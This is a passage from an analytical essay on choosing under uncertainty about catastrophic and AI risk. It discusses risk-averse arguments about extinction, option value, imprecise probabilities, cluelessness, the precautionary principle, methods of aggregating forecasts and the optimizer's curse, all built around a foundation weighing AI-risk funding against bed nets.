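Very slight optimism about the future reverses this. Kruus finds that four of the six estimates fall below $100 again if the chance that the future contains more good than bad is 50.1% instead of 50%. But in the same model, a 50.1% chance makes the long-term future worth about 10 trillion years of good life, and a 49.9% chance makes it worth minus 10 trillion. In size, each figure is 25 times the value of the lives of everyone now alive. It is hard to see how a forecast of the next million years could justify choosing one over the other.

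The result also depends on how many people will live. Kruus calculates that if the future population is very large, a chance barely above 50% that the future is good overall would make its expected value enormous. Under the projection of only 20 to 30 billion more births, no chance is high enough. So people who expect a small future population have less reason to worry about whether the future will be good or bad, but also less to gain from saving it.

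### Preferring extinction to the risk of something worse

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that people who are averse to risk and judge outcomes only by total happiness and suffering may have to prefer an earlier end to humanity, even if they expect the future to be good.

The argument relies on a theory of choice by the philosopher Lara Buchak. In Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others as well as on its probability:

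weight of an outcome = R(chance of doing at least that well) − R(chance of doing better)

R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If R(x) = x<sup>1.5</sup>, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve with a 50% chance of 100 new species and a 50% chance of none. Since 0.5<sup>1.5</sup> is about 0.35, she values the trip as much as seeing about 35 new species for certain, although she expects to see 50 on average. Many people would consider that reasonable.

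Pettigrew then describes four possible futures. A unit of value is one year of life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and the last column applies R(x) = x<sup>1.5</sup>.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | about 1.5% |
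| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the risk-averse weights give the miserable one nearly five times as much weight. A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 or to one that raises the chance of a peaceful and painless extinction by the same amount. Lowering the chance of extinction makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. This adds about a billion units of ordinary expected value, so the first charity is clearly better by that measure, but the second is better under the risk-averse weights.

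Pettigrew gives a second argument, for donors who don't mind risk themselves. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers can't consult the others and has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should go down, which suggests that anyone choosing for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so donors should perhaps choose cautiously on their behalf.

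Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this conclusion. Many readers will take it as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and Pettigrew stays neutral on whether they are right. The result holds for a wide range of extinction risks. With the same attitude to risk, though, it reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as Pettigrew assumed, or if the chance of the miserable future is below about one in 24 million rather than the assumed one in 10 million. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely.

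Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a more practical objection. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two efforts reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a happy or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that humanity could end peacefully, since everyone would have to stop having children. Realistic attempts to cause extinction would mean violence now, and could make a miserable future more likely by leaving survivors in a damaged world. These arguments seem decisive against anyone who would try to hasten extinction. They do less to support preventing it, because a risk-averse donor could do neither and work on improving the future instead.

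Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question the climbing example. They think the leader should go down because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent, not because cautious attitudes deserve extra weight. If cautious attitudes deserved extra weight in general, it might be wrong to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew avoids that result by limiting the principle to choices that could harm people.

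Choosing for future people raises a further problem, because what we do now affects who they will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a parent can have a child now, who would face a gamble between a very happy life and a very unhappy one, or a different child later, who would certainly have a satisfactory life. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would enjoy risk, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice.

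Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows that the cautious rule can fail to respect people's attitudes even when everyone already exists. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would leave one with 11 and the other with 0. Both are cautious, with R(x) = x², so the flip is worth only 2.75 to each and both would refuse it. But the flip would certainly raise total welfare from 10 to 11, so someone who applies the same cautious attitude to the total, as Pettigrew's argument does, would flip the coin. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes requires looking at each person's prospects separately, and that no known way of doing this gives acceptable results when a choice affects who will exist.

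### Leaving the decision to survivors

One reply to all these doubts is the option-value argument. Extinction is permanent, but if we are unsure whether the future will be good, we can keep humanity going, learn more, and let better-informed people decide later. In Bostrom's version, people who are unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

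In the example of the two human natures, the argument could justify even the work against war. If people in a violent world always recognised how badly things were going and brought them to an end, that world would be worth 0 instead of −60. Stopping the war would then be worth 0.1 × 100 = +10 on average.

But violent people seem the least likely to do this. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post, asks why a world would be so terrible if its people were able and willing to reflect carefully and agree to stop. If people did so in only one in ten of the violent worlds, stopping the war would still save a future worth about −39. The future would be worth saving only if they did so in more than four out of five.

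The post quotes several writers who reached similar conclusions. Lukas Gloor argues that if thoughtful altruists willing to change their minds end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. Gloor expects most of the suffering to come from irreversible mistakes. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant stars before they have thought carefully about morality, they may be too far apart to coordinate afterwards.

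The objection is strong, but the option still has some value. Well-meaning people might bring about a moderately bad future because they overlooked something, and they could then correct it. Gloor accepts that future discoveries could change what we think is worth preventing, and that option value makes reducing extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. The post recommends spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives, not on making extinction more likely.

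Cautious decision rules create another difficulty for the argument. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine civilisations on two planets, with a 70% chance that both become utopias and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. A utopia scores 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology with a 50% chance of working that would let it prevent the other civilisation as well. Someone with R(x) = x² considers the gamble on each planet unacceptable, yet scores waiting for a chance to avoid both gambles at −15.5 and ending humanity now at −2. Waiting scores lower because the middle outcome of two empty planets takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. So someone who accepts Pettigrew's rule can't always rely on option value as a reason to delay, though one could equally take this as a reason to doubt the rule.

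### Reasons to expect a good future

Another answer to these doubts is that the future will probably be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defend that conclusion in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, although they think the option-value argument is weak. A simple reason for optimism is that people mostly try to make things better. Forethought expects that some future people or other agents will try to produce as much good as possible, and that far fewer will try to produce as much bad as possible. That is a reason to put the chance of a good future above 50% without predicting events millions of years ahead.

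But most of the harm people do isn't deliberate. Pettigrew takes a long happy future to be a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, because human welfare has risen so much over the past thousand years. Pettigrew also notes that the average welfare of farm animals has fallen sharply over the past few centuries as their numbers have grown. Whether the past supports optimism therefore depends partly on whose welfare counts. Future people might treat digital minds as badly as people now treat farm animals, or they might extend their concern to both.

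A positive average value for the future isn't enough to decide which risks to work on either. In the two-natures example, the future is worth +20 on average, but stopping the war is still harmful.

### The people who would die

All of these doubts concern what happens after a catastrophe is averted. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, points out that extinction would also mean the premature deaths of everyone alive, 7.6 billion people when the post appeared. That is a reason to prevent extinction even if future generations don't count, as in Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending.

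Adding these deaths to the calculation isn't always enough, because in Kruus's model even slight pessimism about the long-term future outweighs them. The reply is stronger if it appeals to what we owe people. Most of us think it would be wrong to let everyone die in a preventable war because their descendants might be cruel. Similarly, a doctor treats a patient without first asking whether the patient's grandchildren will make the world worse.

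Extinction might be bad for other reasons too. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses theorists who think humanity's existence has value of its own, beyond the welfare of future people. Pettigrew is doubtful. He suspects that we value humanity for what it could do, such as making art and caring for one another, and that people in a long, miserable future would do little of this.

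The interests of people now alive don't depend on any of this, and they give the same reason to stop a war as to stop an asteroid. But they give little reason to prevent an extinction two hundred years from now, since hardly anyone alive today could expect to be alive then.

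## Choosing when no single probability can be defended

Each of the foundation's advisers gave a single probability. Many people who study a risk such as extinction from AI can't honestly do that. They may be sure that the chance is between one in a million and one in two, but have no reason to say 2% instead of 5%. Such a person has an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities.

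Advocates of no-regret policies often appeal to this kind of ignorance. If nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, it seems sensible to do whatever is right for every probability that nobody can rule out. This works only if those probabilities all lie on the same side of the break-even probability. Otherwise, people also need a rule for acting on a range of probabilities, and different rules can lead to different choices.

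### Three rules for acting on a range

In the foundation's $1 billion choice, the programme saves an expected 8 million lives times the probability of catastrophe, and the nets save 200,000, so the break-even probability is 2.5%. A cautious rule, which philosophers call maximality, is to prefer an action only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Another rule is to choose the action whose lowest expected value in the range is highest. The foundation could also use an average of the range and maximise expected value.

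| | Range of 3% to 20% | Range of 0.1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by the programme | 240,000 to 1.6 million | 8,000 to 1.6 million |
| Better on every probability | Programme | No answer |
| Best worst case | Programme | Nets |
| Best on the average of the two ends | Programme | Programme |

If the range is 3% to 20%, the programme saves more people than the nets at every probability in it, so every rule favours the programme. The foundation doesn't need to argue about whether the risk is 4% or 15%. If the range is 0.1% to 20%, the three rules give three different results.

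Even the averaging rule can favour either option, depending on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, at which the programme saves 804,000 people. But when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, forecasters often prefer the geometric average, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. That gives 1.4%, at which the programme saves only 113,000 people and the nets are better.

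Which option the worst-case rule favours depends on whether the foundation counts lives saved or expected deaths. The table counts lives saved, so the worst case for the programme is a low risk, where it does little good. If the foundation counts expected deaths, the worst case is a 20% risk, which means 1.6 billion expected deaths if it does nothing. The programme would reduce that figure by 1.6 million and the nets would reduce it by 200,000, so the programme leaves fewer expected deaths in the worst case. Both ways of counting lead to the same choice when there is a single probability, but they may not when there is a range. People who say they are planning for the worst could be counting either way.

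The two ranges differ only at the bottom, so the foundation still has to decide whether 0.1% is credible. It also needs a range for how much of the risk the programme would remove. Suppose the risk is between 5% and 20%, well above the break-even probability, but the programme might remove between 0.03% and 0.3% of it. The programme then saves between 120,000 and 4.8 million people, and the every-probability rule again gives no answer.

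### Whether governments should use the estimates for AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because forecasters can't justify one to a sceptic. Insurers predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.

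That leaves forecasters' own judgements, which vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. On the foundation's figures, the nets are the better choice under nearly all the superforecasters' estimates, while the experts' range includes the break-even probability.

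A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another. So someone who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million could still have an excellent record.

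Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, presumably including the foundation. They think governments are different because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they couldn't reasonably reject. They therefore want policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

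A commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are needless or would make things worse. The commenter liked the idea of policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether such policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

This seems right. A policy that would help even if the risk were negligible is justified at the bottom of the probability range. Under the every-probability rule, leaving AI unrestricted would also have to be justified at the top. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a reason to treat the two ends differently, which is that people who want to restrict others should bear the burden of proof. But that principle is about when governments may coerce people, so it counts against a ban on releasing AI models openly much more than against paying for safety research.

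Their claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that confining powerful AI to a few developers would concentrate power and make society less resilient. Judging whether restrictions raise or lower the risk can be easier than estimating the risk itself. We can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how many crashes there will be, because we have records of crashes with and without them. We have no such records for AI catastrophes and restrictions.

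### Measuring ignorance separately

Experts could report how much they don't know instead of giving a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows how with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of rolling a star is 4/6. The gap between these figures comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If asked for a single probability, you might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

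For a catastrophe, Lohn asks experts to divide their certainty into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

In one study, a group of forecasters sceptical about AI catastrophe put its probability at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn points out that the two groups could still have the same Belief:

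| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, both groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They should discuss how much evidence there is that it won't, because that is where they disagree. Nobody asked the forecasters whether they saw the evidence this way, so we don't know if they did. Lohn would like policymakers to ask experts for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability. According to the brief, the study's researchers have since said that alternatives of this kind deserve more weight.

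These questions are useful, but answering them wouldn't settle what the foundation should do. If the foundation treated Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range, both groups' ranges would include 2.5%, even though one group's probability is above it and the other's is below. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on the probability, particularly when experts disagree.

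Combining experts' views is also difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe happening, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the method. Lohn calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming.

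Lohn expects that so much ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same ignorance and conclude that governments should avoid aggressive policies. Ignorance alone doesn't justify either conclusion, so an official also needs a rule for choosing or a view about who bears the burden of proof.

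### When even the direction is unclear

If work on catastrophic risk might backfire, its possible effects can range from good to bad. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being "clueless" about an action's distant effects.

Simple cluelessness doesn't make choosing harder. If you stop to chat with a friend in the street, you slightly change the timing of both your days, and eventually which children people conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant, but you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you stop than if you walk on, so the possibilities cancel out and you can ignore them.

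In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one action would systematically have better effects, different reasons to think that the other would, and no clear way to weigh them, so the possible effects don't cancel out. Mogensen's example compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. The malaria charity's bed nets might speed up population growth, which could strain natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals, or lead to more inventions. Each of these could affect humanity's long-term prospects for better or worse.

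Anthony DiGiovanni applies similar reasoning to pausing AI development in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). A pause could give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It could also come too early to help, or restrain only the most responsible developers while others catch up. Someone might study these possibilities at length and still be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to reduce existential risk or increase it. If forced to guess, they might say "reduce", but the guess would feel arbitrary. DiGiovanni argues that they can reasonably suspend judgement.

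Suppose the foundation could spend its $1 billion on a campaign for a pause. On one credible weighing of the arguments, the campaign lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, which saves 800,000 lives in expectation. On another, it raises the chance by one in 100,000, which causes 80,000 deaths in expectation. The campaign is better than bed nets on the first weighing, but worse than both the nets and doing nothing on the second. The every-probability rule therefore doesn't support even the worth-doing version of the no-regret claim. If the foundation counts all the distant effects of bed nets, the rule may not support the nets either.

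Having no answer is different from judging two options equally good. If the foundation thought the campaign and the nets were exactly equal, any small argument for the campaign should settle the matter. DiGiovanni's example is an open letter calling for a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. If it later had 40,000, that would be slightly more evidence for a pause, but it would hardly help someone who had no idea how to weigh the main arguments. Similarly, the foundation could study the parts of the problem it can resolve and still not know whether the campaign would help.

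The foundation has to do something with its money. DiGiovanni suggests that when total consequences don't settle a choice, people can turn to other moral reasons, such as a duty to end ongoing atrocities or a rule against causing harm. Those may be good reasons, but they won't necessarily favour work on catastrophic risk. They also can't establish the best-option version's claim that such work has the best consequences on every credible forecast.

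### The case for using a best guess anyway

A precise Bayesian thinks a rational person should have one probability for each possibility and revise it as evidence comes in. On this view, the foundation should make its best guess about the campaign and act on it, however unsure it is.

One argument for this is that choosing is unavoidable. Phillips-Robins (2022) applies it to American regulators in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. Some economists say that catastrophic risks involve "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can give numerical probabilities. Phillips-Robins replies that this idea is incoherent in practical policymaking, because people can't refuse to make decisions the way they can refuse a bet. Someone waiting at a crossing either crosses or doesn't, and either way acts as if the danger had some particular probability. Similarly, a foundation that buys nets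 acts as if the chance of catastrophe is at most 2.5%, so it may as well consider whether it believes that.

DiGiovanni answers that a choice doesn't necessarily reveal a belief about consequences. The foundation might buy nets because it thinks it owes more to people who are in danger now. This is a fair answer for a private donor, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to compare costs and benefits and give the public some idea of how large the benefits are likely to be.

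A precise Bayesian could also say that anyone with a range of probabilities should average them with equal weights, but what counts as equal weight depends on how one describes the problem. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. The chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a unit is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/4 if every face area is equally likely. The foundation has the same problem with its range of 0.1% to 20%, because one kind of average favours the programme and another favours the nets.

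The best argument for giving exact probabilities is probably their record in geopolitical forecasting, where superforecasters who give them do significantly better than chance, even on murky questions. If they had declined to, they might have thrown away useful information. DiGiovanni accepts something like this, but doubts that it extends to the effects of an action on the distant future, for which there is no record of success. That distinction seems reasonable. The forecasting record gives the foundation some reason to trust a careful estimate of the chance of a pandemic in the next ten years, but very little reason to trust one about a civilisation in ten thousand years.

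Critics also find the every-probability rule too permissive, since under it we may not even be able to say that bed nets do more good than granting wishes. DiGiovanni attributes this to trying to weigh every consequence for everyone, forever. The rule works well enough for ordinary aims. If someone wants to avoid injury, for example, no credible set of probabilities would make wandering blindly into a road the better choice.

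The dispute is still active. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, which announced a 2026 essay competition, DiGiovanni now argues that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse for an impartial altruist to justify any judgement about which of two actions does more good. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays criticising this argument and that Thornley won first prize. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence about who is right, since DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own argument.

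Neither position supports the view that forecasts don't matter. According to the precise Bayesian, the foundation should act on its best forecast, and a better forecast might change what it does. On DiGiovanni's view, if the foundation has no defensible forecast, it has no reason to think the work does more good than the alternatives.

### How quickly influence on the future fades

A sceptic can accept precise probabilities and still doubt that anyone can improve the distant future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) examines this doubt while assuming precise credences, expected value, and a morality that counts everyone's welfare equally. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and there are few historical examples of anyone predicting the effects of their choices even a century later. Tarsney notes, though, that in Tetlock's data on experts, accuracy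 declined towards chance but remained significantly above it.

Tarsney focuses on work meant to put the world into a lasting better state, such as survival instead of extinction. The work is valuable only while it makes a difference. That difference can disappear because the better state ends, or because the world would eventually have reached it anyway. If the chance of losing the difference is r per century, the difference lasts 1/r centuries on average, as survival does in Thorstad's basic model.

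In one of the paper's two models, humanity stays on Earth with no further growth. In the other, it settles the stars and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

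The reason is the same as with a small chance of a time of perils. Suppose a $1 billion project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and 10 billion people live in each century. If r is 50%, preventing extinction adds two centuries on average, so the project saves 20,000 future lives in expectation, a tenth as many as the same money would save if spent on nets. A 0.1% chance that r is only one in a million would raise the project's expected total to about 10 million.

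The funder must also be able to defend the figure of 0.1%. If the chance could be anything from one in a billion to 0.1%, the project saves between about 20,000 and 10 million lives. The number saved by nets lies within that range, so a funder who follows the every-probability rule again has no answer.

### Planning for the worst

The precautionary principle, in its strong form, holds that if we can't rule out serious harm, we should take precautions against it. Buchak (2019) reports in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, thinks it reflects people's tendency to focus on how bad a harm would be and neglect how likely it is. Precautions also carry risks, so a principle that forbids every serious risk may forbid the precautions too.

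Even so, Sunstein has defended a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. When officials can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and some would be catastrophic, it can make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein adds that they should consider the precaution's costs and the dangers it creates. This may be the most promising way to defend work on catastrophic risk without forecasts, but the qualifications themselves require forecasts. If a pause in AI development could cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one, officials have to judge which is more likely. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks, partly because it gives no definite guidance, and instead recommends numerical estimates of costs and benefits alongside a careful explanation in words.

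Comparing worst outcomes is also a problem because most precautions make a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible, so the worst outcome is just as bad with or without them. Buchak gives an example with two climate policies. The figures below are for future people, and the last column gives extra weight to bad outcomes, using the function R(x) = x<sup>2.5</sup> in Buchak's theory of risk.

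| | Chance of drastic warming | Value if it happens | Value if it doesn't | Expected value | Risk-averse value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow emissions | 5% | −10,000 | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Limit emissions | 1% | −10,000 | 0 | −100 | −248 |

Limiting emissions has a lower expected value, but someone this averse to risk would still prefer it. Buchak thinks we should choose as if future people are about that cautious, because we don't know their attitudes and shouldn't impose risks on them that they might reasonably refuse. Someone who looks only at worst outcomes has no reason to limit emissions, since the worst outcome is −10,000 under either policy. But Buchak thinks nobody could reasonably put all the weight on the worst outcome, because that would leave no room for pursuing anything good.

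Buchak's approach still needs probabilities, but it lowers the break-even probability. If limiting emissions always removes four-fifths of the risk, it has the higher expected value when the risk would otherwise be above about 5.9%. With the risk-averse weights, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. People who are sure that the risk is at least 3% could then agree to limit emissions, where they might have disagreed on expected value alone. People who think the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20% would still have to decide how seriously to take the low end.

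## How agreement across forecasts can mislead

Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines an opera enthusiast, Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis thinks Eleanor should be suspicious, because the best option by one standard is rarely the best by another. Someone who says that work on catastrophic risk is the best option on every forecast is making a similar claim.

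The two standards may well be related. People who run fast tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is seldom the best discus thrower. One reason is that elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Chance also matters, because only one athlete is the fastest while many are nearly as fast, and one of those will probably throw further.

Two standards are much less likely to agree on the best option when there are many options. Suppose 100 projects are scored on two standards, with bell-curve distributions and a correlation of 0.5. The project that comes top on the first standard has only about a 10% chance of coming top on the second, although its expected score there would still beat about nine-tenths of the projects. With only two projects, the chance would be two-thirds. Lewis adds that agreement is also less surprising if the standards are closely correlated, or if a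 few options are so far ahead that small differences don't matter.

### A plan that survives every forecast

Suppose an engineer who works on AI safety puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. Over several years, she raises her forecast to 50%. She keeps the same job, works the same hours, saves the same amount for retirement, and supports the same laws.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising. If each safety project would remove a fixed share of the risk, raising the forecast from 1% to 50% makes them all 50 times as valuable and leaves their order the same. Her job may also suit her skills better than any other. But her savings, her donations and her views on regulation involve comparisons with things that don't become 50 times as valuable. On the figures for the foundation's $1 billion, she should recommend bed nets at 1% and the programme at 50%. If she would do the same in every part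 of her life on both forecasts, either all her choices happen to have break-even probabilities outside that range, or something other than the forecast is determining them.

Lewis treats this kind of stability as a clue to bias. He gives the example of people who come to accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly, and then conclude that the best way to improve it is the global poverty charity they already supported. They usually point to some benefit the charity might have for the future and observe that direct work on the future is speculative, but they tend not to ask whether the charity's effects on the distant future are any less speculative.

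Supporters of catastrophic-risk work can do the same in the other direction. If the engineer's forecast fell to 0.01%, she might start stressing that her research also makes ordinary software more reliable. That could be true, but someone looking for the best way to make software reliable would probably not have started with her project.

She may still be right, since a biased person can have good arguments. Lewis suggests looking at groups of people instead. If those who were already committed to a cause reach a conclusion much more often than everyone else, that suggests bias, although they may simply know more. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, AI experts gave higher estimates of the probability of extinction from AI than superforecasters did. This might reflect their knowledge, or it might be because people who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers.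 Lewis says that he used to make suspicious arguments for global poverty work himself, and he doubts that his decision to stay in medicine is really based on the merits.

A simple check is to ask the engineer which forecast would make her change her plan. If she can name one, the plan depends on forecasts after all. Otherwise, she should look for her real reasons outside the forecasts.

### Which forecasts to include and how to combine them

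Suppose the foundation now consults three forecasters, who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. Two of the three estimates are below the break-even probability of 2.5%, so they favour the nets. The foundation can combine the estimates into a single figure in several ways.

| Method | Combined estimate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | Nets |
| Arithmetic mean | 17% | Programme |
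| Geometric mean | 1.7% | Nets |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | Nets |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean of three estimates is the cube root of their product. The last method takes the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and converts the result back to a probability.

The choice of forecasters matters as much as the choice of method. Every method favours the nets if the foundation leaves out the forecaster who says 50%, and the programme if it leaves out the one who says 0.1%. If it keeps all three and adds a fourth who says 5%, even the two kinds of geometric mean disagree, at 2.2% and 2.6%. So an advocate who reports that all credible forecasts support the same action should also say how they decided which ones were credible. A panel of people who work on AI risk may agree because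 people who think the risk is tiny were unlikely to join it.

The arithmetic mean is very sensitive to high estimates. If 19 forecasters say the chance is zero and one says 50%, the mean is 2.5%, which reaches the break-even probability. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, since a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

Many people who have studied how to combine forecasts recommend the geometric mean of odds as a default. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested it in 2014 on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and it did better than both the arithmetic mean and the median. It did better still when they pushed the result further from 50%, which helps if forecasters are too cautious. The geometric mean of odds also beat the arithmetic mean on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. But giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered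 more than the choice of mean. With that weighting, the arithmetic mean did better than an unweighted geometric mean of odds.

This evidence is useful but doesn't settle the foundation's choice. The methods usually differ by no more than three percentage points when forecasts lie between 10% and 90%. Here they differ by a factor of eight, and the question is about extinction, for which nobody has a record of past answers.

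There is also an accepted exception for estimates that come from models with incompatible assumptions, only one of which can be right. The arithmetic mean is the correct one to use in that case. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean as the better general rule. Toby Ord often favours it too when the aim is to calculate expected value. He imagines two surveyors who inspect a rented house. One puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50%, and the other puts it at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, which suggests the house is safe, but few people who heard both estimates would sleep there.

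Ord gives another example, in which every kind of average fails. Three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had held the king, so the third player must have it. The two forecasts of 50% together imply a 100% chance because each player knew something the other didn't. If both had been repeating the same rumour, the second forecast would have added no information.

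In a real estimate of AI risk, the way the results are summarised can change which option is better. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.7%. If the break-even probability is 2.5%, the nets are the better choice at 1.6% and the programme is better at 9.7%.

Bates argues that the average risk is misleading here, since more than half of the probability lies on a risk below 3%. A plan designed for the average may suit neither a safe world nor a dangerous one. This is a good objection when the two worlds need different plans, but it is weaker for a grant whose benefit is proportional to the risk, because the large benefit in the dangerous world can make up for the small one in the safe world. Bates also recommends spending much more on finding out which kind of world we live in,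 which makes sense whether or not one accepts this objection.

The foundation's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the pessimist, who says 50%. If it thinks one of the three forecasters is right, and gives the other two equal credence, it should fund the programme as long as the pessimist has more than about a 4% chance of being right. Weighting all three equally gives the pessimist a 33% chance, which the foundation may not believe. If it can't defend any weights, it has an imprecise credence and needs a different kind of rule.

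### The option that looks best

Forecasters can also agree about an option because they all make the same error. People usually choose what to support by comparing estimates, and the highest estimate is often too high.

Suppose the foundation is considering three programmes, each of which would really save 180,000 people, compared with 200,000 for the nets. Its estimate for each programme is equally likely to be 220,000 or 140,000, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three will be 220,000 unless all three come out low, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate therefore averages 210,000, which is 30,000 too high. Seven times in eight, the foundation will choose a programme over the nets and save 20,000 fewer people.

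James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), they found that someone choosing among options whose true values are one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

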